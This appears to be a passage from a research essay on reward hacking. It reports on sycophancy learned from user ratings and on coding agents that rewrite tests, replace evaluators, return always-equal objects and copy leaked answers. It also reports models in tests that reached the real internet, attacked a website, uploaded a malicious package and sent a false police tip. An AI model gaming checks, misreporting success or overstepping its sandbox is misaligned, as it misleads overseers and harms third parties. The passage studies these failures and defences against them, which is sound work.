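In a further test, only 2 percent of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with the others. Using a model grader to remove problematic conversations helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent most real users, but this is less reassuring because a small minority was enough for the model to learn the harmful behavior.

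OpenAI had a milder problem with a system used by hundreds of millions of people. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

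Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and users in a trial of the update seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as did the new reward signal, so the two shared a weakness.

On this evidence, the update was a case of gaming, because training exploited some users' existing preference for agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, leaves open the possibility of tampering as well, since it blames the company's heavy reliance on short-term feedback, which neglected the way people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. If weeks of flattery made people rate flattery more highly, the model was also changing its graders, which would count as tampering in a diagram with a variable for the users' standards. To find out, OpenAI would have to ask the same users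 to rate a fixed set of replies before and after those weeks.

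## Tests and scoring code within reach of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete programming tasks. A program usually scores the work by running tests, so the agent can't raise its score by flattering a reader. But the tests and the scoring program are files and processes on a computer, which coding agents have the skills to change.

### From a task to a recorded score

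A typical run starts with a software project inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. The agent reads a task, such as a bug report, edits the project and runs whatever tests it can find. A scoring program then runs the final tests and records a result, which becomes the reward in training but only goes into a table of scores in a benchmark.

| Part | Access the task requires | Further access agents have had |
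|---|---|---|
| Task description | Read | None |
| Project code | Read, write, run | None |
| Visible tests | Read, run | Write |
| Hidden tests and reference solution | None | Read |
| Scoring program | None | Read, write, run code inside it |
| Recorded result | None | Write |

A modeler who looks only at the middle column can place the scoring program outside the environment, like the fixed reward function of an MDP:

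> agent's edits → project code → test results → score

The last column adds two kinds of arrow. Write access creates a second route to the score:

> agent's edits → tests or scoring program → score

Read access to the reference solution adds only a dotted arrow from the solution to the agent's edits, meaning that the agent can see the solution when choosing its edits. Copying a leaked answer is therefore gaming, while rewriting the scoring program is tampering because it changes how the reward is computed.

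Putting the scoring program on another machine doesn't fully separate it from the agent, because the program still has to accept the agent's work and usually run it. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the handover as a separate step between the agent's work and the scoring. They studied 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 public ones on three benchmarks, and found reward hacking in 69 percent of the 456. The selection included exploits that researchers had deliberately elicited, so this is not the rate in ordinary use. The agent typically first attempted an exploit 60 percent of the way through the run, after doing some legitimate work.

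### Scoring code assumed unchangeable

The evaluation group METR tests models on software and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several ways OpenAI's o3 interfered with its scoring. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that found and returned the correct answer the scorer had already computed. The program also disabled a step the scorer needed to measure the running time. In another task, o3 changed how the software compared two values, so that any answer counted as equal to the right one. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success.

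In all three tasks, o3's code could reach the scorer's data or functions while the scorer was running. A diagram that shows the scoring program as a fixed function has no arrow to represent this access.

An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one task. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks were also harder and the agent software was different, so the comparison doesn't show how much read access alone contributed. The true rates may also be higher, since METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other found.

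A scorer that the agent cannot edit may still depend on something the agent supplies. In one run that Zheng and colleagues examined, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A separate verifier rebuilt the project from scratch and checked it, but the agent's submission contained a setting that turned off part of the checking, and an invalid proof earned full marks. It would be a mistake to include that setting in the node for the scoring program, because the agent controlled it as part of the submission.

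### Answers assumed hidden

Many coding benchmarks use problems that programmers have already solved in public projects. The solution may remain in the project's version history, which the agent can search, or on the internet. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks to find out how often agents had earned their passes. On SWEBench Pro, which uses real software projects, the results changed sharply from one model to the next:

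| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts as hacked if any of the model's passing attempts on it involved hacking. Most of the recent decline in hacking came from agents no longer taking answers from version history. Across the five benchmarks, these cases fell from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 with GPT-6 Astra.

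Part of the decline could come from how the rates are calculated, because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. This explains little of the change for Fable. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 hacked 67 percent and Fable 5.1 hacked 11 percent. A more serious problem is that access to version history and the internet varied between the sets of runs, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the decline to better alignment. The newest models may be less inclined to look for answers, or fewer answers may have been available to them.

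A leaked answer can also leave no trace in the submitted work. In one task, agents had to work out which records in a telecom company's data belonged to the same customer. According to Zheng and colleagues, one agent found the task's source files in a public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Another worked from the records it had been given. Both received full marks, and the scorer could not have distinguished them because it received only the final file.

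The leak can even be in the data the agent is supposed to use. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that nearly duplicated the training data. Across models, tasks and prompts, judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1 percent of their decisions. The rate was 72.5 percent when the shortcut was near-duplicate data, but 16.3 percent for a task whose data contained no pattern to learn.

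### Test results assumed to track the specification

Tests normally stand in for a written specification, so a modeler may treat "passes the tests" and "meets the specification" as one variable. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated the two by making them conflict. In some tasks, they changed one expected value so that a correct program would fail. In others, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that no ordinary program could pass both. They told agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so agents could pass only by taking a shortcut.

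OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks with one wrong value that were based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in large software projects. On the contradictory versions, it passed 54 percent. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. The agents used four methods, and these don't all count as the same kind of reward hacking:

| Method | Classification |
|---|---|
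| Rewriting the tests | Tampering, because the tests determine the score |
| Recognizing a test and returning the answer it expects | Gaming |
| Counting calls, so that the same question gets different answers | Gaming |
| Returning an object that counts as equal to anything | Depends on the boundary |

The last method is ambiguous because the agent's code defines how to compare the object, but the test's result depends on that comparison. The agent has exploited the test if the modeler assigns the comparison to the project, but has changed the reward process if the modeler assigns the comparison to that process.

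On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, rewriting tests accounted for more than 79 percent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in more than 14 percent of cases. Two models with similar cheating rates could therefore tamper with tests at very different rates.

Some apparent cheating could be misunderstanding. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified following a wrong test by saying the program should stay compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misread the task. Misreading is possible because, in ordinary programming, a test is sometimes more up to date than the written description. Misunderstanding is harder to accept as an explanation when two tests contradict each other, since no reading of the requirements satisfies both.

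### Evaluations assumed closed off from the world

A diagram of a sandbox normally leaves out the internet because the sandbox is supposed to block it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four incidents in which a configuration mistake connected Anthropic's models to the real internet during cybersecurity tests, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

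These incidents suggest that telling a model about a boundary is no substitute for enforcing it. They are poor evidence that the models wanted to escape, since the models had been told that nothing outside was real.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers a different set of cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the behavior much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

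Only some of these actions have an obvious connection to a score. Getting past a restriction on data may help an agent finish its task. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to a local police department, and it is less clear what an agent could gain from that. The police department may not be on any path from the agent's actions to its score, so a diagram drawn to find tampering could show the reward channel accurately and still omit the harm.

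*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by removing web access from its internal tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had already built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The same review found configuration mistakes that models had used, but no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling.

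### Measures that make a split true

An engineer can delete an arrow from the diagram only by removing the corresponding route from the machine. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much each of six common measures would achieve on its own by asking, for each recorded exploit, whether the measure would have made that route impossible.

| Measure | Estimated effect on tasks with an exploited weakness |
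|---|---|
| Scoring in a separate environment | Removes 82–95% for each of four kinds of weakness |
| Hiding the scorer's files until scoring starts | Removes most leaks of protected information |
| Running the agent without administrator rights | Removes about half of leaks and of control over scoring files |
| Making task files read-only | Removes a third of control over scoring files |
| Blocking the network | Removes 2% |
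| Restricting low-level system operations | Removes 2% |

The four kinds of weakness in the first row are leaked information, control over scoring files, unauthorized files entering the scorer, and a score read from somewhere the agent controls. None of the six measures helped when the scorer treated a crash as a pass or when the tests themselves were inadequate. Those faults lie in how the scorer interprets its input, which isolation does not change.

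Making test files read-only offers limited protection because an agent can change how a test behaves without editing it, for example by altering other software that the test loads. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests were particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but did not stop agents from recognizing tests or manipulating comparisons. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored their performance on those tasks.

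Blocking the network helped only a little on the benchmarks in Zheng and colleagues' collection because most exploits there were local. Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the software company Cursor in which 57 percent of 731 runs involved looking up the original solution outside the project. A network block would help much more with runs like those.

Estimates based on recorded exploits also assume that an agent would not find another route. Luo and colleagues tested that assumption by repairing three tasks and running agents on them again. In one task, the repair removed an answer from the version history, and the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the sandbox, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the engineers removed that copy, no agent reached the protected information in the new attempts.

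In another task, three models had each downloaded a published description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct. They had used different websites, so blocking individual addresses would not have worked, and the engineers blocked all external access. One of nine new attempts passed, and it did so without cheating. Three tasks are too few to estimate how often repairs fail, but they show why a modeler should include a variable for the protected information, not just for the file where an agent first found it.

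Developers face the same problem in training, where a leak can directly reinforce the behavior. Luo and colleagues report that DeepSeek saw agents seek answers through unintended routes during production training and responded with controls on files and network access. The developers of the model MiMo-V2.6 use an agent to search training environments for leaks. The reward seeker that Qi and colleagues trained shows what can happen without such measures.

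### Measures that only discourage crossing it

Instructing an agent not to cheat does not block any of the ways it could cheat. The measured effects of such instructions vary enormously with the model and the wording.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, GPT-5, programming puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, o3, programming puzzles | More than 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt, GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
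| Option to stop and ask for a person, GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, o3, SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |

These figures come from Zhong and colleagues' contradictory tasks. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Both this instruction and the option to ask for a person gave the agent an acceptable alternative to passing the tests, which may explain why both worked well in some settings. However, the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

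Simply forbidding the behavior has done less. METR added instructions, such as one not to cheat, to a task that o3 often hacked, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions had almost no effect. o3 still planned to hack in most runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.21 percentage points.

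Penalties make cheating less rewarding, but the agent can still tamper with the tests or scoring code. Suppose a pass earns 1, an honest attempt passes 30 percent of the time, and a monitor catches 60 percent of cheating. If an agent that gets caught earns 0, cheating earns 0.4 on average, compared with 0.3 for honest work. If it earns −1 instead, cheating averages $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so honest work earns more. But a subtler method that the monitor catches only 20 percent of the time averages $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and training would favor it.

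The detection rate in this example is realistic, since Zhong and colleagues' better monitor, Claude Opus 4, caught 57 to 65 percent of cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. METR therefore recommends using a monitor to find exploits and then repairing the scoring function, instead of punishing the model. The monitor still has to find the exploit, but training no longer rewards the agent for hiding it.

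### Gaming, imitation or an incentive to control reward

These cases don't establish that coding agents want to control their reward. Many are gaming, including most of those on SWEBench Pro, where agents copied answers without changing the scorer. Even an agent that rewrites a test may only be trying to finish the task as it understands it. METR also points out that a model receives no reward for its benchmark score. Its behavior on a benchmark is evidence of what it learned in training, where similar actions may have earned reward.

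The agents could also be imitating programmers, who sometimes write code just to satisfy a test. Language models are trained on a great deal of their work. METR's human test-takers provide some evidence against this, because they had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. But the comparison is rough, since people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. The rise and fall in hacking between successive models also seems too abrupt for imitation alone to explain, though differences in access could have caused part of it.

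Misunderstanding alone doesn't explain o3's behavior either. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. These answers show that the model could recognize the problem when asked, but they don't explain why it had chosen the plan.

Some attempts to exploit the scorer look more like habit than calculation. In one METR task, o3 often tried to read answers that did not exist. In 43 percent of the cases that Zheng and colleagues studied, reviewers could not match the exploit to a known kind of weakness, and in about half of these, the attempt relied on something the scorer never used. An accurate diagram shows no incentive for such actions. They could come from a habit that was rewarded in training, but an agent pursuing a high score with mistaken beliefs about the scorer might act the same way.

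Hacking also does not seem to come from one general tendency. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted exploits and found that a model's hacking in one setting did not predict its behavior in another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured hacking rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all far lower than the rates in several other tests. A strong, general drive to control scores would probably produce more consistent results, though some exploits are also easier to find than others.

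Experiments could separate the explanations by changing one link at a time:

| Experiment | Imitation of people | Habit that training rewarded | Pursuit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model before reinforcement learning | Hacks already | Hacks rarely | Hacks rarely, if training created the goal |
| Seal the tests throughout training, then open them | Still hacks | Hacks less | May hack if the goal arose in other tasks |
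| Tell the agent convincingly that the tests no longer affect its score | Still edits them | Still edits them | Stops |
| Offer an unfamiliar route to the score | Ignores it | Ignores it | Takes it |

The third experiment applies Kenton and colleagues' criterion for a utility to the link between the tests and the score. Højmark and colleagues' results for o3 are better explained by pursuit of the score than by imitation, but they concern coding style, and choosing a style is a much smaller step than rewriting a test.

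The last experiment requires exploits that researchers can detect reliably. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants such exploits in 89 coding environments and tells agents progressively more about them. If an agent uses an unfamiliar exploit only after learning that it raises the score, imitation and habit become less plausible explanations for its behavior.

Whichever of these explanations is correct, an engineer has good reason to seal the tests, but the explanations predict different behavior afterward. An agent acting from habit may keep trying to edit a file it can no longer change, while an agent pursuing its score is more likely to look for a copy the engineer forgot to seal.
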